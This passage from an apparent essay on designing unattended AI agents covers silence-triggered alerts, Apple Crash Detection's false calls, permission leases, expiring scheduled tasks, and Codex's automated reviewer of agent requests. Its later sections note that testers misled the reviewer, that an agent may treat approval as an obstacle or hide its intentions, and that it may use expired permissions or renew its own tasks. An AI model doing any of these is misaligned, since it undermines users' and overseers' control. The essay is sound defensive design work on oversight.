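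A company that believes its users want a follow-up could ask them. At the end of the conversation, the recipe bot might offer to check on Sunday how the dinner went. If the user says yes, the message becomes one she requested. Fewer people would probably receive follow-ups, since many would ignore the offer, but the company would have much better grounds for thinking that the recipients wanted them.

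### Reminders that the law requires

Companies have less reason to send messages that encourage people to stop using a product, but California requires one kind, a reminder to take a break. The requirement is part of SB 243, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025 and which Feng and colleagues describe as setting disclosure and safety requirements for companion chatbot platforms. Some of the law's duties cover users of any age, but the break reminder, which took effect in January 2026, covers only users the operator knows are minors. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, the operator must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

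Unlike a re-engagement message, this timer fires when the user keeps talking. The operator has to decide how long a pause must be to end a conversation. If five minutes away restarted the count, a teenager who chatted all evening with short breaks would never see a reminder. A teenager who talked for two hours and fifty minutes every night wouldn't see one either.

Telling people that a chatbot is not human may do little if they already know it. Feng and colleagues' participants had built their companions' timers and memory themselves and still experienced the companions as having wishes of their own. They were adults who understood these mechanisms, though most had never programmed before, so a reminder might affect a 14-year-old differently. A reminder to take a break also doesn't stop a companion from messaging a teenager an hour after she has put her phone away. Feng and colleagues argue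 that rules should also cover when a companion may write first and whether it must respect a user's refusal.

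## Alerting other people when the user does not respond

Agents that escalate on silence message other people when the user does not respond. For example, an elderly man's assistant might write to his daughter if he has not replied by noon. An unwanted message to the user wastes some of the user's attention. An unwanted message to someone else can also frighten that person, reveal something private, or lead to an unnecessary ambulance call.

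Whoever sets up the alerts has to decide how long the agent waits, what evidence it needs besides the silence, whom it tells and how much it says. These choices depend on one another. For example, the user's daughter can put up with a vague message and an occasional false alarm. An ambulance crew needs an address, and the agent should have much stronger evidence before calling one because crews can't deal with many false alarms.

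### How often silence means an emergency

Suppose a check-in service has a million users who live alone and have agreed to send a short message by noon each day. A user misses the deadline on 2% of days because she overslept, went swimming or had a dead phone battery. An emergency that prevents her from replying happens on one day in 100,000. On an average day, 20,000 users who are fine miss the deadline, along with 10 who need help. An agent that sends an alert after every missed deadline would therefore send about 2,000 false alerts for each true one.

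More generally, the number of false alerts per true alert is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,m f}{e h}$$

Here $e$ is the chance of an emergency on a given day and $m$ is the chance that a user who is fine misses the deadline. $f$ is the share of harmless silences that lead to an alert, and $h$ is the share of emergencies that do. Both are 1 unless the agent makes a further check before alerting anyone.

A daughter who is one user's contact would get about seven false alerts a year and, on average, one true alert every 274 years. The alerts may still be worth sending. If each false alert leads to a ten-minute phone call, 2,000 of them take 333 hours, and many people would accept that to find one person in time. But contacts, like users, may respond more slowly after many false alarms.

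The risk also varies between users. If a frail man has a one in 1,000 chance of an emergency each day, alerting on silence alone produces about 20 false alerts for each true one.

A second signal can help much more than a small change to the deadline. Suppose that in 90% of emergencies, but only 1% of harmless silences, home sensors show that nobody has moved since breakfast and the front door has stayed shut. The agent could also ring the user and ask, "Are you all right?" Suppose 95% of people who are fine answer within half an hour, and nobody in an emergency does.

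| What the agent requires before alerting someone | False alerts a day | Emergencies caught, out of 10 | False alerts per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline | 20,000 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Missed deadline and unanswered call | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Missed deadline and no movement | 200 | 9 | 22 |
| All three, if the checks fail independently | 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| All three, if half of those not moving also miss the call | 100 | 9 | 11 |

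The last row is more realistic than the one above it because the two errors are related. Someone who is fine but hasn't moved since breakfast is probably asleep, and so less likely to hear the phone. A developer who multiplies the two error rates as though they were unrelated would expect only a tenth of the false alerts the service actually sends.

Waiting longer also helps. If only 0.2% of users who are fine are still silent at six in the evening, the ratio for silence alone falls to 200 to 1. But by then, a user who fell at eleven in the morning will have been on the floor for seven hours.

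### Apple's crash detection on the ski slopes

Apple introduced Crash Detection in September 2022 on the iPhone 14 and its new watches. According to Apple, a device that detects a severe car crash sounds an alarm and displays an alert for 10 seconds. If the user neither calls for help nor dismisses the alert, the device starts a 30-second countdown with loud whoops and strong vibrations. It then calls the emergency services, plays a recorded message that gives its location, and texts the location to any emergency contacts the user has set up. Apple turns the feature on by default.

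Apple's Crash Detection calls emergency services only if its sensors detect an impact and the user then doesn't respond, so its countdown can last seconds rather than the hours a daily check-in needs. But Apple developed the feature using data from driving and car crashes, and it may mistake a skier's sudden stop or hard fall for a crash.

Dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated calls from the ski areas during one weekend in December 2022, none of which involved an emergency (KUNC, *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls*, 2023). In the New York Times, Richtel reports 185 calls between 13 and 22 January. That rate fits the total of more than 500 for January in 9News' *911 call center inundated with calls from skiers' Apple devices*.

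Japanese fire departments had the same problem. AppleInsider reports that one department in Nagano Prefecture received 919 calls between mid-December and 23 January, of which 134 were false, most of them from Crash Detection. In the city of Gujo, 135 of 351 calls in the first 23 days of January were similar false alarms.

The skiers were conscious and could have cancelled most of these calls during the countdown, but many didn't notice it through their helmets and thick clothing. Skiing both set off the sensors and made the alarm harder to hear, so the sensors and the countdown failed together. A phone could also check what its owner does next, since someone who skis on to the bottom of the slope is clearly conscious.

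### What dispatchers did with the calls

Each false call took time even after a dispatcher suspected it was false. In Summit County, if the skier did not answer a return call, a sheriff's sergeant called and texted, and then asked the ski patrol to look for them. One Sunday in January, 11 of the 30 calls the centre had received by late morning came from crash detection. Smaller centres had fewer staff to handle such calls. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* describes a Minnesota county with one dispatcher on duty at a time, where an official estimated that false calls had taken up nearly 30 hours of work.

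Grand County's sheriff, Brett Schroetlin, decided in late December that operators should no longer follow up on automated calls from the slopes if nobody spoke. He reasoned that none of these calls had been real emergencies and that another skier would usually see someone fall and call for help.

The sheriff's rule was a reasonable use of limited staff, but it defeated the feature's purpose on the slopes. A skier knocked unconscious among trees would produce the same silent call, and an operator following the rule would ignore it. AppleInsider reports that dispatchers in Utah raised this possibility and wanted skiers to leave the feature on. Workload may explain much of the disagreement, since the Utah dispatchers were getting three to five alerts a day, while Grand County was getting 20 to 30.

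### What Apple changed

Apple sent four employees to watch the Summit County dispatchers for a day in January 2023. Apple's *About iOS 16 Updates* lists "Crash Detection optimisations" in four iPhone software releases, without explaining them. Apple has also doubled the time a wearer has to respond, from 20 seconds to 40. An earlier version of its instructions gave 10 seconds for the alert and another 10 for the countdown.

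Apple also tells people whose phones have called emergency services by mistake to stay on the line and explain, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Directs Users Not to Hang Up on Operators* (2023). If they hang up, the dispatcher has to investigate why another caller went silent.

There is little evidence of how well the changes worked. Summit County's sheriff said early on that an update had made no difference, and MacRumors (2023) noted in February that the effect was unclear, partly because people take time to install new software. An undated notice from Colorado's Livermore Fire District still describes crews searching for people who turn out to be unharmed.

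### The rescues

One night in July 2023, a car fell 400 feet from a cliff on Mount Wilson, near Los Angeles. An iPhone alert gave rescuers the location, and one of them said that without it the driver "probably would've bled out", according to The Star's *iPhone alert leads rescuers to driver after 400-foot fall from cliff* (2023). Thubron's *iPhone crash detection saves Ohio teen who fell asleep at the wheel* describes a 16-year-old who was unconscious and trapped in her truck when her phone called for help in August 2025. She woke when she heard the dispatcher's voice and stayed on the line for 22 minutes, and her mother says crash detection is the only reason she is alive.

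Highways News' *One life saved, one wasted call-out* describes a woman whose car rolled 330 feet down a Welsh mountainside in June 2025 and caught fire just after she got out. Help came within 20 minutes. She was conscious and might eventually have found another way to call for help, so the Ohio case is better evidence for calls that don't require the user to respond.

These accounts come from the people involved, and nobody can know what would have happened without the phones. They also don't show how many false calls Apple's devices make for each rescue. Still, they make it hard to argue that Apple should have removed the feature because of false calls from ski slopes. It seems more reasonable to keep it for car crashes and require stronger evidence before it calls from a mountain.

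A correct alert can also arrive too late to help. An alert from a young man's iPhone reportedly woke his mother after he had died in a car crash in Punjab (Eastern Eye, *Apple iPhone feature that alerted Honey Singh’s nephew’s family after his death*). Someone who agrees to be an emergency contact may learn of a death from an automated text.

### Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliation

The most extreme known case of escalation on silence is Perimeter, a command system that the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to ensure nuclear retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Its nickname, Dead Hand, recalls the controls that stop a train when the driver lets go, but in Perimeter silence would have helped trigger a retaliatory nuclear strike.

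By most accounts, silence was one of several conditions. A senior official first had to switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors then had to detect signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system had to lose contact with the military command. If all this happened, authority to launch would pass to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would transmit orders to the surviving missiles.

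Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, argued that Perimeter made war less likely. Leaders who received an uncertain warning could turn it on and wait, because they knew retaliation was possible even if they died. A silence trigger can let people put off a decision they might otherwise rush, which is a serious argument for having one. However, Perimeter's trigger conditions were not independent, because a single accidental nuclear explosion near the command centre could have both set off the sensors and cut the communication lines.

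The record on Perimeter is thin. Yarynich is a major source for both David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) and Nicholas Thompson's Wired article of the same year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Some accounts describe a more automatic system, and it is unclear how much freedom the officers had to refuse. Russian officials have confirmed that the system exists but have published little about how it works or whether it has changed.

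### Where OpenClaw sends an alert

An owner could build a check-in from OpenClaw's heartbeat by adding a line to its checklist, such as "If I haven't written since last night, alert my daughter." A separate delivery setting also affects whether the alert reaches her.

The default setting is "none", which according to OpenClaw means the heartbeat still runs but the harness sends nothing outside. If the man adds the line and changes nothing else, his agent might notice his silence every half hour, but its alerts won't reach his daughter unless it contacts her with another tool. The default protects his privacy, but he could wrongly believe that she will be alerted.

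If he changes the setting to "last", the harness delivers the alert to the last external channel used in that session. This is often his own chat, in which case the alert goes to the person who isn't answering. If the session last exchanged messages with a plumber, the plumber could learn that an elderly man who lives alone has been silent since yesterday. OpenClaw allows direct messages by default, so the standard settings wouldn't prevent this. Running the heartbeat in a fresh session doesn't change where the alert goes, because delivery still follows the main session.

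The setting makes sense for its ordinary purpose of sending an alert to whichever app the owner is using. It is a poor way to choose an emergency contact, because the most recent contact may be a stranger. The owner can instead name a channel and a recipient for emergencies in the settings. OpenClaw advises against putting phone numbers in the checklist, because the checklist's text goes to the model. The owner should also send a test alert, because the harness skips delivery if the named account doesn't match one he has set up.

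### Chatbots that notify a parent or trusted contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering a ChatGPT feature called Trusted Contact. An adult user can name one other adult, whom OpenAI may notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. The feature responds to what the user writes, and OpenAI's published rules do not make a user's silence a trigger.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a contact has to accept an invitation within a week, so a contact who doesn't respond has not agreed. If automated monitoring finds a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then read the conversation and decide whether to send a notification. The notification gives the general reason and encourages the contact to check in, but doesn't include any details of the chat.

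OpenAI aims to complete the human review within an hour, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Apple's devices call after 40 seconds with no review, which suits a person who may be bleeding but would be hard to justify for an ambiguous remark in a chat. OpenAI also warns that a notification may misrepresent how someone feels and that the feature is not an emergency service.

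Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts about it. Signs of acute distress trigger these alerts, so they too depend on content.

OpenAI has good reason not to use silence as a signal here. Every chatbot conversation ends when the user stops writing, usually because they have finished. Silence after a message about suicide is more worrying, but the message already justifies a review, and waiting to see whether the user writes again would delay help.

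### Choosing whom to tell and how much to say

An agent that can read someone's email and calendar may know far more than a contact needs. For example, it may know that a man who has stopped responding missed a hospital appointment and had been writing to a lawyer about his will. The agent could tell his daughter only that he has not answered since noon yesterday and ask her to call him, which gives her enough to act on. If she can't reach him, the agent might tell her about the appointment, provided that he agreed to this beforehand. An ambulance crew would need his address and medical conditions immediately, but not the correspondence about the will.

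The emergency contact may be the person the user is in danger from. Suppose a woman leaves a violent husband and turns off her phone so that he can't find her. Her agent notices that she has stopped replying and sends her last location to her emergency contact, who is still her husband. A second signal might not prevent this, since a phone left motionless in a hotel room could look like evidence of an accident.

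The agent probably can't tell from a contact list whom a user would want it to alert. A developer could let users name people the agent must never alert, leave location out of the first message, and make it easy to turn off escalation without notifying the contact. Users should also choose a contact specifically for these alerts, because a user may not want the person listed as her spouse or next of kin to know that she is missing.

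Contact lists also go out of date. A man may have fallen out with the sister he named six years ago, which makes his permission to tell her stale authority. Or her old number may now belong to a stranger, which makes it stale context. An agent could ask him twice a year to confirm the contact, and ask her whether she still agrees, since he can't consent for her. OpenAI lets contacts remove themselves at any time, which helps when a contact no longer wants the role but not when the user has forgotten to update a phone number.

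If the contact doesn't answer either, the agent must decide again whether to alert someone else. Moving down a list until someone replies makes a response more likely, but it also tells more people that the user hasn't responded. Ideally, the user would decide in advance how far down the list the agent may go.

### The cost of not alerting

A service that never contacted anyone would send no false alerts, but in the earlier example it would leave ten people a day without help. A service that contacted someone only when its sensor had detected no movement since breakfast would still miss one of those ten, perhaps a woman who has had a stroke but whose dog keeps setting off the sensor.

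Developers are likely to hear more about false alerts than about missed emergencies. The Colorado dispatchers could count the false calls they received and complain to Apple, but nobody has a comparable count of people whose devices failed to call. One woman told Richtel that her watch often mistook her spin classes for accidents but did nothing when she fell hard while running for a bus. Someone with a worse injury might not have been able to tell him about it. A company that adjusts its system mainly in response to complaints could therefore make it call for help too rarely.

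People may also rely on an alert that won't come. A daughter who used to ring her father every evening might stop once an agent starts checking on him. If his computer crashes and the agent stops running, she will hear nothing, just as she would if he were well. If the agent normally sent her a weekly message confirming that it was still checking, a missing message would at least let her know to start ringing again.

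## What a timer may and may not authorise

A train's dead-man control stops the train when the driver stops responding, whereas the Soviet Perimeter system would have reacted to silence from commanders by helping to launch a nuclear strike. Someone who leaves an agent running can add a safeguard like the train's by setting the agent's permissions to expire unless she renews them.

### The train driver's dead-man control

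The simplest dead-man control is a handle or pedal that the driver has to keep pressed, and the brakes come on if he releases it. This protects passengers only if a driver who collapses releases the control. In January 2003 a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney. His train reached a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and left the rails, killing him and six other people. Investigators found that the weight of his unconscious body had apparently kept the pedal down. Marks near the pedal suggested that some drivers wedged it with a signal flag to avoid leg cramp.

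In a separate investigation, the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, also noted that the weight of a driver's lower leg can hold the pedal in place. It cautioned that devices that test alertness might work less well on busy city lines, where drivers already have a lot to do.

Under *49 CFR 229*, the device known in the US as an alerter monitors a train driver's use of the controls instead of checking for steady pressure. If nothing changes for a set time, it gives a series of audible and visible alarms. It then brakes the train to a stop unless the driver moves a control or resets the alerter by hand.

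For trains travelling at 20 mph or more, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the set time in seconds as 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, within ten seconds either way. That is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 30 seconds at 80 mph. In both cases the train covers two-thirds of a mile, so the formula limits how far a train can go without a sign that the driver is awake.

An agent that sends one email a day can do little in an unattended hour, but one that deletes a hundred emails a minute could empty an inbox. A cap on the number of actions or the money spent therefore limits the damage more directly than a cap on unattended time.

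The rules also require railways to test the alerter before departure by letting its timer run out until the brakes come on. A developer could likewise let a permission expire in a trial run and check that the agent stops. Herrmann, in *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01*, gives US inspectors guidance on requiring a manual reset to restart the timer. Renewing an agent's permission should also take a deliberate act, because an app left open on a desk, like a leg resting on a pedal, doesn't show that anyone is paying attention.

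### Permissions that lapse: leases in computing

Computer scientists faced a related problem with machines that stop responding. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. In their case, the property was files on a central server. Workstations kept local copies of these files, and a copy became outdated if someone changed the original.

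Under a lease of, say, ten seconds, the server won't let anyone change the file without the approval of the workstation holding the lease. The workstation can use its copy during that time without checking with the server, but must check again once the lease expires. If the workstation crashes while somebody else wants to change the file, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change.

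The server doesn't have to reach the workstation to end the lease. This is the main attraction for unattended agents, because the permission runs out even if a person can't get a "stop" message through. A lease would have helped Summer Yue only partly, because a ten-minute lease on her inbox would still have allowed the few minutes of deletion she watched from her phone.

A short lease means asking more often. If the holder uses the file $R$ times per unit of time and can rely on the lease for a time $t$, the share of uses that require a check is

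$$\frac{1}{1+Rt}$$

On the system Gray and Cheriton measured, a workstation read files 0.864 times a second, so with a ten-second lease it had to check with the server for about one read in ten. Much longer leases reduced the total load on the server only slightly further.

Suppose an agent takes ten actions a day and needs permission for each. A one-day lease covering all of them would reduce this to one question for every 11 actions, or about 91% fewer questions. A one-week lease would reduce it to one for every 71, which removes most of the remaining questions but leaves seven times as long for the user's wishes to change. Short leases therefore seem a good tradeoff unless the user will be away when they end.

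Gray and Cheriton also allow for clocks that disagree. The holder subtracts a margin for clock differences and message delays from the lease term, so that it stops relying on the lease before the lease expires on the server. An agent and the service it uses may run on different machines, so the agent should also stop slightly early.

### A lease for an agent, step by step

Suppose a user is going on a three-week trip and wants an agent to rearrange client meetings while she is away.

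First, the user grants the agent permission to act. She might let it move meetings with existing clients, within working hours, up to five times a day, for one week. The harness stores these terms outside the conversation so that they aren't lost when the conversation is summarised. For any stored item, Ding and colleagues suggest asking what permits it to influence an action, which people and tasks it covers, and whether anyone can undo its effects. If the user can't answer these questions about a permission, it is probably too broad.

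On the sixth day the agent reports what it has moved and asks her to renew. Only an explicit yes should renew the lease. Opening the app shouldn't count, and neither should the agent's own activity, because a lease the agent can renew itself doesn't really limit it. If she is hiking without a signal, the permission lapses and the second week's meetings go unmanaged. She could avoid this drawback by granting three weeks at the start, which seems reasonable when she knows when the trip ends.

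When the permission expires, the harness blocks further calendar changes, even if the model still treats the permission as valid. This has to be a rule in software because, as Ding and colleagues observe, nothing in a language-model agent prevents it from using an expired permission to make a tool call. The agent can still read the calendar if the user granted that permission separately.

The last step is a safe shutdown. Braking is usually enough to make a train safe, but stopping an agent may leave a task half done, such as when it has cancelled Tuesday's meeting but not yet booked Wednesday's. The grant of authority should therefore include a short closing period in which the agent can finish or reverse what it has begun, but can't begin anything new. The agent should also cancel its pending wake-ups, stop any background scripts and leave a note about unfinished work.

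Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes an example temporary agent that schedules its own removal for 24 hours after it starts. The software waits for the clean-up task to finish before removing the agent. On this platform, a scheduled task can do anything a user's message can, such as sending emails or changing records, so a lease that covered only the chat would leave the scheduled tasks running.

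### How long a forgotten Claude Code task can run

According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a recurring task in Claude Code expires seven days after it is created. It runs one final time and then deletes itself. Anthropic says the expiry limits how long a forgotten loop can run. A user who wants more time can cancel the task and create it again.

The limit restricts how many days a task can run, not how many times. An hourly task can run about 168 times in a week, and one that runs every minute can run about 10,000 times. A session can also hold up to 50 scheduled tasks. When its time is up, a task runs once more, which a strict lease wouldn't allow. The extra run hardly matters for a task that checks on a software build, but a task that places orders shouldn't place another one because it has expired.

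Claude creates these tasks itself with a tool, so an instruction to keep a job going indefinitely could lead it to replace a task before it expires. A developer who wanted the one-week limit to be firm would have to make the harness ask the user before accepting the replacement.

For longer jobs, Anthropic points users to tasks on its desktop app or its cloud service. The cloud tasks run without permission prompts, even when the user's machine is off. Longer-running tasks are useful because a monthly report can't work if its task expires after a week. But the week-long expiry then protects people mainly while they have a session open, when they need it less. Cloud tasks would be better with an expiry of perhaps three months, and a reminder beforehand, than with none.

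### Pausing when the user looks away

Operator, a browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, could click and type on websites. It required close supervision on sensitive sites such as email and financial services, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*. In this "watch mode", Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume after coming back, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025).

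OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, a wrong food order, a medication reminder with the wrong date and two bulk removals of email labels. OpenAI estimated that asking for confirmation before consequential actions reduced the risk by about 90%.

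Watch mode was a backup for when the model failed to ask for confirmation. In tests, Operator asked in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI later raised this to 94% with a newer model, which asked before every financial transaction in the test. In the remaining cases, only a person watching the screen could have stopped the action.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that Operator's successor also paused when the user became inactive. But the agent could in some cases continue when a user didn't respond to its request for feedback, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

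OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser instead. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says this browser runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes her laptop or turns off her phone. It pauses when it needs information, a login, or confirmation of an action that is hard to reverse or commits her to something, such as a payment. Inactivity is not among the listed reasons for pausing.

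According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, the cloud browser could not log in or make payments, and a task stopped if a site required either. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI later allowed logins. Once a user has signed in, the agent can reuse the session in later tasks until it expires or she clears it. The website sets the expiry time, which may be much later than she had in mind.

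OpenAI has moved from checking that the user is present to checking particular actions. The old design made unattended work impossible on email, where people have many of their chores, and it didn't ensure that the user was watching, since she could move her mouse without paying attention. But the new design depends more heavily on the model recognising which actions are consequential. A payment is easy to recognise, but removing labels from 2,000 emails may look like tidying up.

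### Which actions a timer may lead to

When designing Operator's safeguards, OpenAI sorted actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse them. A workable rule for timers uses two similar criteria: whether the user can undo the action when she returns, and whether it affects anyone else.

The table applies when the agent has had no answer and has no earlier permission for the action. "Only prepare" means the agent does everything except the last step, which it leaves for the user. "Wait" means the agent changes nothing.

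| Action | Can she undo it later? | Does it affect others? | What the agent may do when the timer runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file or email she has let it see | Nothing to undo | Not usually | Proceed |
| Drafting a message | Yes | No | Proceed |
| Editing her own file | Yes, if the harness saves the old version | No | Proceed; without a saved version, only prepare an edited copy |
| Editing a shared file | Usually, but colleagues may already have used it | Yes | Only prepare, as a proposed change |
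| Sending a message | No | Yes | Only prepare |
| Paying | Perhaps, if the recipient agrees to a refund | Yes | Only prepare |
| Deleting | Not if the deletion is permanent | Perhaps | Wait |

A standing authorisation can change the last column. An agent with permission to order coffee every Friday for up to $30 can pay when the timer goes off, because the instruction authorises the purchase and the timer only determines when to make it.

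The main argument for this table is that a mistake in a "proceed" row leaves the user with some tidying up at worst, such as deleting a bad draft, which takes seconds. The main objection is that the table doesn't distinguish small mistakes from large ones. An agent following it must wait for approval to send a colleague a note about a meeting time, just as it must to send a customer a price quote. Waiting is still right as a default, because the user hasn't given permission even if she would probably approve. A user who finds this tiresome can authorise routine replies to colleagues in advance.

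Some actions can also be reversed only for a limited time. An email in a bin that empties after 30 days is easy to restore after a weekend away but not after a six-week voyage. Moving a private email to such a bin could count as an edit if the user will be back before it empties, and as a deletion otherwise. The user in OpenAI's test could correct the misdated medication reminder in seconds, but only if she noticed the error before missing a dose.

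The harness should classify an action by its effects rather than its type. Editing a file may publish a website if another program automatically deploys every change. Reading a web page can disclose private information if the agent puts that information in the address it requests. The harness should also treat a large batch of changes more strictly than a single change.

### When waiting does the harm

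Doing nothing is sometimes unsafe, though the table treats it as safe. Suppose a hotel is holding a $180 room for a user until six o'clock. She has asked her agent to plan the trip but hasn't approved the room, and her flight lands at nine.

The agent should first try to keep both options open. It could ask the hotel to extend the hold, since arranging the trip is already its job. If the hotel refuses but offers free cancellation until midnight, booking the room seems justified because the user would almost certainly want it and can cancel when she lands. The agent would be relying on her presumed consent, and the passing of six o'clock gives it no additional authority.

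If the only rate is non-refundable, the agent should let the room go, even though she may land in a full city with nowhere to sleep. The agent knew at noon that she would be on a plane at six, so it could have asked before she boarded whether it might spend up to $200 if the choice came up.

A failing server is a harder case because the delay also hurts other people. Suppose an online shop's disk will fill up at two in the morning, after which customers can't place orders. The shop takes $300 an hour and the owner wakes at eight, so waiting costs about $1,800. The agent could delete old records, which is free but may destroy something the owner needs for her taxes. It could also rent extra storage for $20 and cancel it the next day. According to the table, the agent should only prepare payments, but waiting for the owner would plainly be worse than renting the storage.

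An emergency exception could cover such cases if serious harm will occur before anyone can answer, the step is minor and reversible, and the agent reports it immediately. The agent should still try to wake the owner. It should never use the exception to delete the records, because a mistaken deletion would be just as permanent in an emergency.

If an exception allows an agent to act in emergencies, the agent may treat too many situations as emergencies. An attacker could also invent one, for example with an email claiming that an account closes tonight unless someone pays. It would be safer for the harness to confirm the emergency from something it can measure, such as free disk space, and for the owner to approve a small emergency budget in advance, such as $50.

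### Other limits to set before the run

Timers should be opt-in, as the reaction to Claude Code's 60-second timer suggests, even though some people who would benefit will never turn them on. When a user turns one on, the harness could have her choose which kinds of question the timer covers and when the setting expires. A setting she chose for one overnight job in July shouldn't still apply in November.

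A countdown should be visible from the start and show both the deadline and what will happen then. Because a countdown can push people into a hasty answer, a "wait for me" button would help by stopping the clock without forcing a decision. The harness could also stop the clock when the user starts typing. Someone who has left the room won't see the countdown, so the harness could, like a train's alerter, move from a quiet signal to a more noticeable one, such as a phone notification.

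When a timer fires, the agent should check again whether to act. For a scheduled purchase, the harness could take these steps:

1. Confirm that the permission hasn't expired and that the user hasn't cancelled it.
2. Look for anything she has written since she gave the instruction, in any conversation, and have the model judge whether it changes the plan.
3. Fetch the current price, stock and delivery address instead of relying on the saved ones.
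4. Check that the purchase fits the remaining budget and that an earlier run hasn't already made it.
5. Place the order at once, on the condition that the price is still the one it has just checked.

The condition in the last step covers the seconds between checking and paying. Rechecking takes time and tokens, and every extra check can fail. If the shop's price page is down, the agent should skip the purchase and tell the user, but it needn't cancel a morning news summary just because one website failed to load.

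Spending limits need a total as well as a maximum for each purchase. An agent that may spend $30 at a time and runs every hour could spend $720 a day without breaking its limit. Runs need limits too. On Cloudflare's platform, a task that repeats at a fixed interval skips a run if the previous one is still going, but a task on a calendar schedule can overlap with itself. An interval task also continues after an error, so a broken job could fail every 30 seconds for months unless the developer sets a maximum number of failures. Hard limits can stop a job at an awkward point, but reserving part of the budget for the closing steps reduces that risk.

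Active hours restrict an agent to times when the user can notice a mistake and object. Applying them to everything would remove the benefit of overnight work, so it makes more sense to apply them to messages, payments and veto windows. If a user's active hours are 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. and the agent gives three hours' notice at 9 p.m., the window should run for one hour that night and end at 10 a.m. the next day. The agent also needs to know which time zone to use. Claude Code uses the local time zone where it is running, which may differ from a travelling user's.

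### Who answers for an absent user

When an action needs an answer and the user is away, there are four possibilities.

| Who answers | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The agent can't exceed its permission | Work stops, and delay can cause harm |
| A clock | Works at any hour, and the user can know the result in advance | Gives the same answer to every question |
| Another person | Can use judgement and ask questions of their own | May lack authority or knowledge, and may see private information |
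| Another model | Can review every request within moments | Can miss dangers, and attackers may mislead it |

The first option is practical with the right software. Anthropic's developer toolkit lets a permission request stay pending indefinitely, and also supports a saved pause like ZenML's. But people find ways to avoid the waiting. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything. A strict rule may protect people less than a looser one if it drives them to switch it off.

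A second person helps only if they are ready and authorised to act. The train at Waterfall had a guard in the rear carriage who could have applied the emergency brake. His lawyer told the inquiry that he had been in a microsleep of up to 30 seconds, and neither training nor procedures had made him responsible for the train's speed. A colleague whom an agent contacts at midnight could likewise be asleep or lack the authority to act.

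OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to request permission for anything outside. With Auto-review on, a separate agent decides these requests by considering what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues argue for separating the agent that does the work from the one that approves requests, because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which gives it a reason to treat approval as an obstacle.

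In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, presented as illustrative, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 requests. The ratios depend on the work and on how tightly the developer restricts the sandbox.

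The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer caught 90.3% of cases where the agent went too far on its own, for example by weakening security or destroying data. It caught 99.3% of attacks that used malicious text to try to make the agent run harmful code or leak secrets. If all seven denials were correct and the reviewer caught 90.3% of dangerous requests, it missed about 0.75 dangerous requests per 10,000 actions. That is few for one programmer, but a company running a million actions a day would have about 75 misses daily. The real rate could be higher or lower, since artificial cases may not resemble ordinary work.

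Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer and that it can't provide guarantees. The reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, and a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looked harmless. For routine requests, the reviewer seems a better substitute for a person than a timer is, provided the sandbox is tightly restricted and irreversible actions still go to a person.

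A reviewing model is also better at judging whether an action is dangerous than at guessing what the user prefers. If Codex can't determine from the conversation whether the user wants her new page on the test site or the live one, a reviewing model with the same conversation can't either. It should send the question back to her and wait for her answer, however long it takes.

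## Review and responsibility for unattended runs

A user who returns after an agent has run unattended can no longer approve or veto what it did. She can still find out what happened, undo what can be undone, and change the agent's permissions before its next run. If the agent has harmed someone else, that person will also want to know who is responsible.

### What a record has to show

Suppose the owner of a small shop has an agent that checks her stock at two every morning and reorders whatever is running low. She has turned on a ten-minute timer for its questions. One night the agent asks whether to buy paper from her usual supplier or a cheaper one, gets no answer, and picks the cheaper one. Someone reconstructing this run would need five things:

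| What the reviewer needs | What the record could hold |
|---|---|
| What started the run | The 2 a.m. schedule that the owner created on 3 March; actual start 2:04 |
| Whose permission the agent relied on | The owner's instruction of 3 March to reorder stock for up to $200 a night, valid until 30 June |
| What the agent knew | The stock count at 2:04, both suppliers' prices, and the time of the owner's last message |
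| What it did | Order 5518 for $160 at 2:17, with the supplier's confirmation |
| Which questions timed out | "Usual supplier or cheaper one?" at 2:06; no reply by 2:16; the agent chose the cheaper one |

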